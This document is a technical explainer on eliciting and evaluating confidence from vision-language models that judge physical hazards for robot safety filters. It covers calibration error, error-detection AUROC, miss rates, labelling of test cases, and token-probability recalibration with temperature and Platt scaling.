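# Eliciting confidence from vision-language models about physical hazard judgments

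## Hazard judgments and how confidence in them is measured

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text as output. Roboticists have begun to use VLMs for common-sense judgments about physical danger. Ordinary collision avoidance uses only the shapes and positions of objects, so it cannot represent the fact that water ruins electronics or that a metal cup should not go into a microwave. A VLM can often supply such facts, but some of its answers are wrong and read just as fluently as the correct ones. A robot that acts on these answers therefore needs an estimate of how likely each one is to be right, which is called the confidence in the answer.

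A hazard judgment is an answer, chosen from a fixed set of options, to whether a pictured situation or planned action is physically dangerous. A spatial-relation judgment is an answer to whether one object stands in a given relation to another, such as above, left of, inside or near. Suppose a robot arm is about to carry a cup of water over an open laptop, and a camera sends a picture of the table to a vision-language model (VLM). Asking the VLM whether the movement is unsafe elicits a hazard judgment, and asking whether the cup is above the laptop elicits a spatial-relation judgment. The correct answers can differ, because an empty cup above the laptop does no harm, while a full one beside it may be about to swing across. A depth camera can check directly whether the cup is above the laptop, but whether the movement is unsafe depends on what people count as dangerous.

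Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, worked this case through on a real arm. They built a safety filter, which is software that alters or blocks a robot's commands when they would break a constraint. Their system maps the table with a depth camera, labels the objects, and sends the labels to a language model (GPT-4o) along with the name of the held object. For the cup of water the reply reduces to a pair, (laptop, above), meaning that the cup must stay out of the space over the laptop. The software stretches the laptop's measured outline upward, past the reach of the arm, and fits smooth shapes around the result. This gives a function $h$ that is positive outside the forbidden column, zero on its surface and negative inside. Then, 45 times a second, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

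$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{cmd}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(q,u) \ge -\alpha(h(q))$$

Here $q$ is the joint positions, $u_{\text{cmd}}$ the joint velocity commanded by the operator or the robot's own policy, $u$ the velocity the filter sends instead, and $\alpha$ an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Far from the column, the constraint permits almost any motion. At the surface $h$ is zero, so the constraint forbids any motion further in. If an operator steers the cup straight at the laptop, the cup slides around the edge. The full version adds a penalty on tilting the cup and further constraints for collisions and joint limits.

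GPT-4o received only labels in that system, with no image. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a VLM that receives the camera image and the task, and responds by calling one of a few predefined functions. For "move the cup of coffee next to the laptop", the output names the cup, the laptop, a spill hazard and the restriction "avoid_above", and the software again builds a column of forbidden space. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler safety layer that doesn't use geometry. A VLM judges the instruction and the scene, and the software either forwards the robot's action or replaces it with an order to hold still.

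In the systems that build a column, everything after the model's answer is geometry and control theory. The control theory provides guarantees, but only for the constraint that the model supplied. If the model's answer is "safe", the system builds no column, and the filter lets the cup pass over the keyboard. For this reason, *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) identifies failed detections as a crucial uncertainty and includes a probability of detection in its safety bound.

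Neither tabletop system passes along a confidence with the constraint. Brunke and colleagues sent each question several times and took the majority answer, but a 5–0 vote has the same effect as a 3–2 vote. When the answer is doubtful, a filter that also received the confidence could widen the column, slow the arm, or hold the cup still and call a person.

### Five signals

A VLM generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, then feeds it back into the network to compute the next. If the prompt asks whether the movement is unsafe and requires a "Yes" or "No" answer, the first step might assign 0.81 to "Yes", 0.17 to "No" and the remaining 0.02 to all other tokens. Engineers can derive a confidence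 score from this process in five ways.

- Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the token that carries its answer, here 0.81.
- Stated confidence is a number or phrase in the output text, such as "90%", that expresses how likely the answer is to be right; papers call it verbalized confidence.
- Self-consistency sampling puts the same question to the same model several times with randomness on, and uses the share of agreeing answers, so that eight "Yes" out of ten gives 0.8.
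- A prompt ensemble puts several rewordings of the question to one model ("Is this unsafe?", "Could this movement damage anything?") and combines the answers or their probabilities.
- Multi-model disagreement is how far the answers of different models to the same question diverge, with wide divergence counting as low confidence.

Which of these methods an engineer can use depends on their access to the model. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei et al., 2025) distinguishes white-box methods, which read a model's internal numbers, from black-box methods, which use only its text. Token probability is a white-box method. The other four can work from text alone, though the last three require extra queries.

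All five produce a number for the model's confidence in its answer, which is easy to confuse with the probability of a hazard. A model that assigns 0.3 to "Yes, unsafe" and 0.7 to "No" has answered "No" with confidence 0.7. Judging whether that confidence is accurate requires checking how often answers given with similar confidence are correct, using cases where people have already established the true answer.

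### Calibration

The first requirement for a confidence signal is calibration, which means that among all answers given confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual example, in which 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct.

No finite test can check this for every possible value of $p$, so the standard measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups answers into bins of similar confidence, usually ten or so of equal width. In each bin $B_m$ it takes the gap between the share of right answers, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, and the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$. It then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by how many of the $n$ answers it holds:

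$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose the VLM makes ten hazard judgments, all at confidence 0.9, and seven are correct. Their bin has an accuracy of 0.7 and a confidence of 0.9, so the gap is 0.2. If the test has no other answers, the ECE is also 0.2. If the test also includes thirty judgments at 0.6, of which eighteen are correct, their bin has no gap and the ECE drops to 10/40 × 0.2 + 30/40 × 0 = 0.05, although the answers at 0.9 are still overconfident by 0.2. With high-risk uses in mind, Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which stays at 0.2 in this example.

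Both numbers have limitations. Ten judgments is a very small sample. Even if judgments given 0.9 confidence are right 90% of the time in the long run, a set of ten will contain seven or fewer right answers about 7% of the time. The absolute value in the formula also hides the direction of the error, and for the cup and the laptop, too much confidence in "safe" is far worse than too little. Wide bins are also crude at the top of the confidence scale, where safety decisions tend to fall. If "safe" at confidence 0.99 is right 95% of the time, the gap is only 0.04, but the hazard is present in 5% of cases instead of the expected 1%.

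### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A confidence signal can be perfectly calibrated and still not separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model's answers on a task are right 80% of the time and the signal is 0.8 for every judgment, whatever the picture shows. All the answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.8, so the ECE is 0, a perfect score. But the signal cannot flag any errors, because a cut-off at or below 0.8 accepts every answer and a cut-off above 0.8 rejects them all.

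Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, raise the same worry about language models in general, and separate absolute calibration from failure prediction, the ability of a confidence signal to tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of the second is error-detection AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

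$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Random confidence scores would get 0.5 on average. The constant signal ties on every pair, so it gets exactly 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones.

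AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers it to calibration measures because stated confidence and agreement between samples may each rank answers usefully, even though stated confidence is often poorly scaled and the share of samples that agree can take only a few values when there are few samples.

An example with ten judgments, eight right and two wrong, shows that a signal can do well on one of the two properties and poorly on the other. One signal gives the right answers confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.62, and the wrong ones 0.80 and 0.55. The right answer has the higher confidence in 14 of the 8 × 2 = 16 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 14/16, or about 0.88. The table compares this signal with the constant one and with a third that gives 0.6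 to every right answer and 0.5 to every wrong one.

| Signal | ECE (ten bins) | Error-detection AUROC | Accuracy on the six most confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 on average (all tie, so the choice is random) |
| Varies from 0.55 to 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 if right, 0.5 if wrong | 0.42 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

ECE ranks the useless signal first and the perfect error detector last. Part of the 0.19 comes from the small sample, since a bin with one answer can only have an accuracy of 0 or 1. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) found the same pattern in one small VLM. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.011 and an AUROC of 0.56, while its token probability had an ECE of 0.053 and an AUROC of 0.95 on the same answers.

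Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor ranking. Recalibration uses labelled cases to fit a simple function that maps raw confidence to better-calibrated confidence. For the third signal, the function only has to map 0.6 to 1 and 0.5 to 0. A strictly increasing function preserves the order of the answers, and therefore the AUROC, so a signal that ranks well still does after recalibration. Recalibration cannot make the constant signal rank answers, because any function of a constant is also constant. This is a good reason to look at ranking first, at least where labelled cases resembling the robot's real ones are available.

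Calibration still matters when the confidence score is used to decide whether avoiding a hazard is worthwhile. Suppose ruining a laptop is a hundred times as bad as taking a detour around it. The detour is then worth taking whenever the chance of ruin exceeds 1 in 100, but an engineer can write that rule into the filter only if a score of 0.01 means a 1 in 100 chance. If the score only ranks cases well, the engineer has to find the cut-off by testing on labelled cases, and find it again whenever the score's scale shifts.

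AUROC compares a model's confidence in its right and wrong answers, so it is undefined when the model makes no errors on a test and unreliable when it makes very few. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.92 for token probability on clean photographs. But accuracy there was 0.99 on 100 items, so the figure depends entirely on how the one wrong answer ranked in confidence against the 99 right ones.

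### Selective accuracy

A robot acts on some answers and sends the others to a person or to a slower and safer path. Selective accuracy, the accuracy on the cases that remain after dropping the least confident ones, reflects this more directly than AUROC does. With the second signal in the table, keeping the six most confident answers gives 6/6. Keeping eight includes the wrong answer with confidence 0.80 and gives 7/8, or 0.875, and keeping all ten gives 0.8.

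Accuracy on the kept answers means little without the share of cases kept. *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics* (2022) describes the two as being at odds, since keeping more cases generally means accepting more errors. There are exceptions, and in the example accuracy rises slightly, from 7/8 to 8/9, when a ninth answer is kept. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) presents a method for image classifiers in which the user sets a tolerable error rate and the method rejects as many images as needed to meet it with high probability. For the arm and the cup, someone would have to go and check each rejected case.

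Papers on selective prediction use "coverage" to mean the share of cases in which the model's answer is kept rather than withheld. The word has a different meaning in conformal prediction, a method that uses labelled cases to turn any score into sets of answers that contain the true one at a chosen rate. There, coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer.

### Missed hazards and false alarms

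All of these measures treat wrong answers alike, but a hazard judgment can be wrong in two ways. The miss rate is the share of truly unsafe scenes that get the answer "safe", and the false-alarm rate is the share of truly safe scenes that get "unsafe". When hazards are rare, misses have little effect on overall accuracy. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026), only 4.06% of the 34,912 robot-navigation frames were unsafe, and one VLM reached 73% accuracy without recognising any of them. The two errors also have different consequences, since a miss might destroy a laptop while a false alarm might add a few seconds of detour. A designer needs both rates to decide how to trade one error against the other.

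## Framing the hazard question and labelling test cases

Measuring calibration, ranking and miss rates requires answers marked right or wrong. If the prompt is "What do you notice about this table?", a VLM may reply that the cup looks rather full, which nobody can mark. An engineer therefore needs a question with a fixed set of answers, and test cases that people have already labelled with the correct answer.

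### A closed set of answers

The confidence signals also depend on a fixed set of answers. Token probability is the chance of a particular word, but the same warning in a free description could begin with "The", "Careful" or "Water". Self-consistency sampling counts agreeing answers, so with free text someone has to decide whether "the water might spill" agrees with "the electronics are at risk". Wording varies even more between models. Requiring every answer to be "Yes" or "No" makes the counting mechanical in both cases.

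The set of answer options should stay the same across test cases. When the options' probabilities add up to 1, the most likely option always gets at least 0.5 if there are two options, but can get as little as one third if there are three. A confidence of 0.5 is therefore the lowest possible value with two options but a moderate preference with three.

*CATWAY* (2026), a study of how a robot should respond to instructions, gets two signals from one closed question. The model picks one of four statements about an instruction: it is clear and permitted, ambiguous, infeasible, or unsafe or not permitted. The prompt labels the statements A to D in an order randomised for each item, so that a bias toward one letter does not consistently favour one verdict. The study takes a vote over ten sampled answers and reads the token probabilities from one answer generated with randomness off.

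The answer options also determine which mistakes a test can reveal. *Hazard or Anomaly?* (2026) points out that a safe/unsafe question does not show whether a model has found a physical danger or merely reacted to something unusual but possibly harmless, such as a teapot on a bookshelf. The study therefore has models recognise hazardous and anomalous states separately.

A middle option between "safe" and "unsafe" needs a careful definition. Farooq and colleagues tell the model that "potentially unsafe" means the scene may become unsafe soon if the robot keeps moving, so the label is a prediction about the next few seconds. A model that cannot tell safe from unsafe might also pick this option as a compromise, and the robot would then receive a confident answer about a doubtful case.

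### How robot systems pose the question

The semantic safety filter of Brunke and colleagues queries its language model about one nearby object at a time, and each prompt includes a few worked examples and a short description of the scene. The filter uses these prompts to determine which of twelve spatial relations are unsafe, whether the arm should be cautious near the object, and whether it may rotate what it holds. For the cup and the laptop, the model returns "above", "caution" and "constrained rotation". "Caution" makes the filter slow the arm's approach to the forbidden region.

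Brunke and colleagues compared asking about one pair at a time with a single prompt that requests all the constraints at once, on a test set of more than 50. The single prompt found 78% of the true constraints, and only 29% of the constraints it produced were correct. Asking about one pair at a time raised those figures to 99% and 60%, so it missed almost no hazards but still produced many unnecessary constraints. They adjusted the final prompt until it was accurate enough on validation data, so a fresh test might give lower figures. Any of the five signals could be applied to the yes/no question about each pair, but the system keeps only the majority vote.

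CORE, a navigation system by Ravichandran and colleagues, gives a VLM the camera image and has it infer the safety rules. The prompt describes general categories, such as things that make the area around them dangerous, rather than particular objects. It also describes four spatial operators: ON, NEAR, AROUND and BETWEEN. The model writes a short justification and then lists the objects and the safe and unsafe regions. For example, AROUND(wet_floor_sign) marks the floor near the sign as unsafe, and BETWEEN applied to a line of cones does the same for the gaps.

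This form lets the robot handle hazards that nobody listed in advance, but it makes confidence harder to obtain. In one simulated hospital trial, the output named a trash can and a table but left out a wet floor sign visible in the image, so there was no judgment about the sign to give a low confidence to. If the detector had found the sign, a closed question about each detected object would at least have produced an answer to score.

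CORE computes a probability of safety for each 20-centimetre cell of its floor map as the fraction of the cell's depth points marked safe. But the points from one image all depend on the same VLM answer. If that answer omits the sign, every visible floor point around it counts as safe. Ravichandran and colleagues list the lack of uncertainty estimates for individual frames as a limitation.

Sosa Guzmán and colleagues compared their menu of predefined functions, which includes one for rejecting the task, with an ordinary prompt on several models. With GPT-4o, the menu cut false rejections from 79.8% to 0 and missed hazards from 25% to 7.5%, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro it raised missed hazards from 0.7% to 23.6%. An engineer therefore has to test the wording and format on the model that the robot will use. Strict formats can also fail completely. In the CORE tests, the small model Llava 13B scored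 0% on 100 images because its output left out the required structure.

In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) have a person state the rule, such as "do not go under tables", instead of asking about danger. A language model then converts the rule into a template with fields for the type of constraint, the object, the distance to keep and the speed limits. The language model is supposed to request clarification when an instruction is ambiguous, but the template has no field for confidence.

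### The three parts of a hazard judgment

A hazard judgment combines answers to three smaller questions: which objects are present, how they are arranged, and whether that arrangement is dangerous. For the cup and the laptop, the VLM has to recognise a cup with water in it, place it on a path over the keyboard, and apply the knowledge that water ruins electronics. If $O$, $A$ and $D$ stand for getting each part right, the chance of getting all three right is

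$$P(O, A, D) = P(O)\,P(A \mid O)\,P(D \mid O, A)$$

Suppose the three factors are 0.82, 0.99 and 0.99. Their product is about 0.80, and the doubt is about the objects, perhaps because the cup is opaque and may be empty. A second camera angle could help. If the factors are 0.99, 0.99 and 0.82, the product is the same, but the doubt is about whether people would call the arrangement dangerous, which another photograph would not settle. A robot given only the combined confidence of 0.80 can't determine which remedy to try.

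The product is also only a lower bound on the chance that the final verdict is right, because a verdict can be right for the wrong reasons. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, tested eleven VLMs on images of a simulated arm working near objects it had to avoid. GPT-5.5 correctly classified 72% of the images as failures or non-failures, but in a separate test it correctly named the object in the gripper only 46% of the time. Some of its correct verdicts may well have rested on a mistaken view of the scene, and could be wrong in cases where the held object matters more.

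The arrangement of objects is itself a source of error. *SafeRelBench* (2026) tested seven VLM-driven agents on household tasks in which safety depended on spatial relations, and on matched tasks in which it did not. The agents' safety failures were closely tied to the relations between objects, not just to the general difficulty of the tasks.

Prompts can ask about the parts separately. *TSHA* (2026), a benchmark of hazard questions, has a model describe the objects and their relations before it proposes any hazards, so that an early verdict is less likely to distort the description. The model then has to point to visible evidence for each proposed hazard, and the confirmed ones become yes/no or single-choice questions. A robot could follow the same order and obtain a confidence at each step. This takes extra queries, though fewer if the depth camera can show how the objects are arranged.

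### How likely is harm, and how sure is the answer?

Suppose the arm spills water on one in fifty trips over the laptop. Almost everyone would still call the movement unsafe, since the arm could easily go around it. A good VLM should therefore answer "Yes, unsafe" with a confidence near 1, even though the probability of harm is only 0.02 per trip.

A prompt that says "Is this movement unsafe? Give a probability" mixes the probability of harm with confidence in the answer. If the output is "Yes, 5%", the robot should avoid the laptop if 5% is the chance of a spill, but discard the answer if 5% is the chance that "Yes" is right. The prompt used by Tabbara and colleagues has a milder form of this problem. It requests "failure" or "not_failure" and then a confidence from 1 to 5, with 5 the highest, but doesn't specify what the confidence is about.

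A clearer wording is "Is this movement unsafe? Answer Yes or No. Then give the probability that your answer is correct." A designer who also needs the chance of harm can ask separately how many of 100 such trips would end with water on the laptop. One labelled case is enough to mark the Yes or No answer right or wrong. Checking the estimated chance of harm takes many trips, real or simulated, because a trip with a 2% risk of a spill will usually end without one.

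Severity is a separate quantity, which *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), a set of 438 generated videos of household dangers, grades on its own four-level scale. A model's doubt about its answer is not evidence of danger. For example, a blurred image of an empty table should lower the model's confidence in "safe" without raising its estimate of how bad an accident would be.

### Where the labels come from

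Distance thresholds are the easiest source of labels. Farooq and colleagues labelled navigation frames from three robots, using laser scanners and other distance measurements. A frame counted as unsafe below 0.35 metres for one robot, 0.5 for another and 0.6 for the third, so a person 0.55 metres away is "unsafe" in one dataset and "potentially unsafe" in another. Farooq and colleagues kept the thresholds out of the prompt to avoid revealing the labelling rule, so some of the VLMs' errors may be disagreements about definitions. Distance thresholds would also give the same label to a cup of water and a dry sponge at the same height above a laptop.

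Contact sensors record actual collisions. Simulation can provide a more detailed record, which Tabbara and colleagues used to label a frame as a failure if the arm, or anything it held or pushed, touched a forbidden object, or if that object had toppled. These labels are precise, but they identify harm only once it has begun, and a filter has to judge the hazard before then.

Labelling semantic hazards, such as water over electronics, usually requires human annotators, who also make mistakes. *SafeStage* (2026) compared automatic labels with human ones on 240 recorded robot runs. The automatic labels flagged 98.77% of the runs that people had marked unsafe. The study uses the human labels as a check rather than as ground truth, because brief contacts and small clearance violations are hard to see on video.

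Annotators also disagree, and benchmarks often delete the disputed cases. *HomeSafeBench* (2025), a home inspection benchmark, had two annotators check each other's work and kept only the hazard locations they agreed on. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) sent 152 of its 1,697 examples to experts for a second review, then revised 71 and removed 65.

Deleting disputed cases gives clean labels, but it is a poor choice for testing confidence because those are the cases where low confidence is appropriate. If three of five annotators call a half-full mug near a laptop unsafe, a confidence of 0.6 in "unsafe" is reasonable and 0.99 is not. It is better to keep the disputed cases, store the votes, and report results with and without those cases. Recording separate labels for objects, arrangement and danger also shows what the annotators disagreed about. For example, they may agree that water near a laptop is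 dangerous but disagree about whether the mug contains any.

The cases should come from the robot's own cameras and tasks. Generated videos and images, which make up part of the benchmark in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), can show accidents that nobody would stage, but they lack the robot's viewpoint, blur and blocked views. CORE succeeded in 95% of simulated trials and 86.6% of trials on a real robot, and most of the additional failures came from locating hazards in space. The label depends on the task as well as the image. The same photograph of a laptop should be labelled "unsafe" for a cup of water and "safe" for a sponge. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues built such pairs by replacing the cup with a cube. Without these pairs, a model that calls everything dangerous would score very well.

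### How many hazards a test needs

The precision of a miss rate depends on the number of true hazards in the test, however many safe cases surround them. Suppose that a VLM misses 3 of 20 hazards, a rate of 0.15. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, gives the range of true rates compatible with that result:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

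With $\hat p = 0.15$, $n = 20$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% Wilson interval for the miss rate is $(0.246 \pm 0.184)/1.192$, or 0.05 to 0.36. The VLM might miss as few as one hazard in twenty, or more than one in three. Larger tests narrow this range slowly.

| True hazards | Missed | 95% interval for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 5% to 36% |
| 100 | 15 | 9% to 23% |
| 300 | 45 | 11% to 19% |

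About 100 hazards is a sensible minimum for a rough estimate of a VLM's miss rate, but supporting a claim that the rate is very low takes more. If a VLM misses none of $n$ hazards, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about $3/n$, so it takes 300 hazards without a miss to support a claim of under 1%. Ravichandran and colleagues allowed for this kind of uncertainty by using 75% in their safety bound after measuring a detection rate of 85%.

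These figures apply to test cases that show separate hazards. Consecutive video frames of one near-collision are almost identical and count as roughly one case. In Farooq and colleagues' navigation data, 962 of the 1,419 unsafe frames come from three recordings, so they compared models recording by recording.

Real hazards are rare, so most testers have to stage them or select for them. At the 4% rate in those navigation data, getting 300 unsafe frames would require about 7,400 frames. Tabbara and colleagues instead chose 250 failures and 250 non-failures. On that mix, the most accurate model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, caught 56.4% of failures and raised false alarms on 4.8% of non-failures, so its "failure" answers were right 92% of the time. With the same two error rates but only 4% failures, they would be right about 33% of the time. A confidence of 0.92 that was calibrated on the balanced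 test would be far too high on the robot. The miss and false-alarm rates carry over if the staged cases resemble the real ones, but the confidence needs recalibrating to the mix of cases the robot meets.

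## Reading the probability of the answer

Token probability needs the least extra computation of the five signals, because the model already computes it to answer. If the model runs on the robot's own computer, reading the probability takes a few lines of code. However, it is easy to misread, and some commercial models do not return it.

### From option tokens to a confidence score

The prompt contains the picture and ends with a closed question, such as "Is this movement unsafe? Answer Yes or No." The engineer has the model generate one token with random sampling turned off and requests the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens at that position. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so 0 means certainty and more negative values mean less likely tokens.

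Suppose "Yes" has a log-probability of −0.15 and "No" has −2.15. The probabilities are then 0.861 and 0.116, and the other 0.023 is spread over every other token in the vocabulary. The next step is to normalise over the options, which means dividing each probability by the sum for the options alone. If $\ell_k$ is the log-probability of option $k$, its normalised probability is

$$q_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

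where $j$ runs over the permitted answers only. With two options, the result depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, which is the log-odds. Here the log-odds for "Yes" is −0.15 − (−2.15) = 2, so

$$q_{\text{Yes}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2}} \approx 0.88$$

Engineers usually reduce these probabilities to a single confidence score in one of three ways. The maximum probability here is 0.88. The margin is the gap between the two largest probabilities, 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. The entropy, $-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$, measures how evenly the probability is spread, so higher entropy means lower confidence. Here it is 0.37, on a scale from 0 for certainty to 0.69 for an even split between two options.

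With two options, the maximum probability, the margin and the entropy all put cases in the same order, so they have the same error-detection AUROC. With three options they can disagree. Suppose one scene gets 0.50 for "safe", 0.50 for "potentially unsafe" and 0 for "unsafe", while another gets 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The maximum probability is the same for both. The first scene looks more doubtful by margin (0 against 0.25), but the second looks more doubtful by entropy (1.04 against 0.69). The main difference for a robot is that "unsafe" has a probability of 0 in the first scene and 0.25 in the second, so the designer should keep all three probabilities as well as the summary score.

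Normalising also hides cases where the model was unlikely to give any of the options. If "Yes" has probability 0.09, "No" has 0.01 and other tokens share the remaining 0.90, the normalised confidence in "Yes" is 0.9, although the model would probably have written something else, perhaps a refusal or the start of a description. Recording the total probability of the options and treating a low total as a failed query would catch these cases.

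### Split tokens, synonyms and option order

The procedure assumes that each option is a single token. A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, may split "unsafe" into "un" and "safe", and "un" could also begin "unclear" or "unlikely". If "un" has probability 0.6, and "safe" has probability 0.9 after "un", the whole word has probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Calculating this requires reading both probabilities, since the first alone would overstate it. Short labels such as "Yes" and "No", or the letters A to D, usually avoid the problem. Running the labels through the tokeniser will show whether each is a single token.

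The opposite problem occurs when several tokens represent the same answer. Most vocabularies have separate entries for "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a leading space. Suppose "Yes" has probability 0.45, "yes" has 0.20 and "No" has 0.30. Comparing only the capitalised forms gives 0.45/0.75 = 0.60 for "Yes", but adding the probabilities of "Yes" and "yes" first gives 0.65/0.95 = 0.68.

When options are labelled with letters, a model may favour a letter or a position whatever the option says. *CATWAY* randomises the order, which evens out this bias over a whole test but leaves it in each single answer. A robot that acts on single answers can ask twice, with the options swapped, and average the log-odds. Suppose the log-odds for "unsafe" is 2.0 when "unsafe" is option A and 0.5 when it is option B. If the preference for A adds a constant $c$ to the log-odds in the first case and subtracts it in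 the second, the average of 1.25 cancels the preference and gives a confidence of 0.78 in "unsafe". Half the difference, 0.75, estimates $c$.

### Temperature and Platt scaling

A normalised probability of 0.88 does not mean that the answer has an 88% chance of being right. Suppose that, on labelled cases, answers with a log-odds of 2 are right only 73% of the time. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing every log-probability by a constant $T$ before normalising:

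$$q_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

With $T = 2$, the log-odds of 2 becomes 1, and the confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.73. A value of $T$ above 1 moves confidence toward an even split, and a value below 1 moves it toward certainty. The engineer chooses the $T$ that gives the right answers on the labelled cases the highest probability overall, which is the $T$ with the lowest average of $-\ln q_{\text{correct}}$. Guo and colleagues recommended this method for image classifiers. It uses the same arithmetic as the temperature setting that controls randomness in text generation, but here it changes only the reported confidence, not which option is most probable.

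Platt scaling fits two constants. If $s$ is the log-odds, or some other raw score, the recalibrated probability is

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a s + b)}}$$

With two options, temperature scaling is the special case where $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$. The constant $b$ can correct a bias toward one answer. If a VLM calls too many scenes safe, a positive $b$ compensates by raising the probability of "unsafe" in every scene.

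Applying Platt scaling to the log-odds for "unsafe" can change which answers have the highest confidence. Suppose one scene has log-odds of 1, so the answer is "unsafe" with confidence 0.73, and another has log-odds of −1.5, so the answer is "safe" with confidence 0.82. Platt scaling with $a = 1$ and $b = 1$ changes the log-odds to 2 and −0.5, and the confidences to 0.88 and 0.62. The order of the scenes by probability of hazard stays the same, but their order by confidence reverses. A large enough $b$ would also turn some "safe" answers into "unsafe" ones. Platt scaling preserves the ranking of confidences, and so the error-detection AUROC, only when it is applied to the confidence score itself. Temperature scaling always preserves the ranking when there are two options. With three or more, it can reverse the order of two cases if the remaining probability is spread differently among the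 other options.

Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, measured the effect of recalibration on eight open VLMs, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, that answered questions about medical images. All eight were overconfident, and the larger ones were not reliably better. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, had an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.65. For the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Platt scaling cut the average ECE of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed questions and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open ones. No prompt wording reduced ECE nearly as much.

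Platt scaling left the AUROC for Qwen3-VL-8B on closed questions at 0.600, so the confidence score still barely separated right answers from wrong ones despite its small calibration error. The calibration gain was also smaller on a stricter measure, which Byun and colleagues included because ECE bins of equal width can be nearly empty when most confidences are near 1. With equal numbers of answers in each bin, the error on closed questions fell only from 0.243 to 0.109. These tests used stated confidence and agreement between samples, but rescaling token probabilities with an increasing function would not change their AUROC either, because it preserves their ranking.

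A better ranking requires new information. Byun and colleagues added a second input to Platt scaling, a score for whether the answer depended on the image, and fitted a weight for each input. This raised the AUROC by about 0.05 on average, mostly on open questions. On closed questions, the difference between the network's raw scores for "yes" and "no" worked better as the second input, raising the AUROC by a further 0.150 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.063 for InternVL3-8B. So the token scores held information about errors that stated confidence and repeated sampling did not capture. With the image-based score, most of the benefit came from the first 10 to 25 labeled cases, and labeling more than 100 to 200 added little.

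### A test on robot navigation

Farooq and colleagues also tested class probabilities on their 34,912 navigation frames from 25 recordings. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision) classified each frame as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The models received either camera frames alone or camera frames plus laser distance readings and the robot's record of its own motion. Each query included 2 to 32 frames, in steps of two, for a total of 96 configurations across models, input types and history lengths.

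For each frame they computed the maximum probability, the margin, the entropy and a fourth score similar to entropy. They then correlated each score with correctness, coded as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A positive correlation for the maximum probability means that right answers tend to have higher confidence. The choice of score made little difference. For Qwen2.5-VL on camera input, the correlations were 0.29 to 0.35 for both the maximum probability and the margin, and 0.31 to 0.36 in absolute value for entropy.

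The choice of model mattered far more. On camera input, the correlation between maximum probability and correctness was 0.06 to 0.29 for LLaVA-OneVision. For InternVL, it was slightly negative at most history lengths below 26 frames and about −0.5 at 26 frames or more, where wrong answers tended to have higher confidence. Adding laser and motion data at those longer lengths raised the correlation to between 0.09 and 0.13.

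Recalibration can't safely repair a signal like this. Fitting Platt scaling to InternVL's long camera histories would probably produce a negative $a$, turning high raw confidence into low recalibrated confidence. The same formula would be wrong as soon as the robot added its laser data. Byun and colleagues, by contrast, found no negative weight on confidence in any of their 160 fits. An engineer who gets a negative weight should discard the signal.

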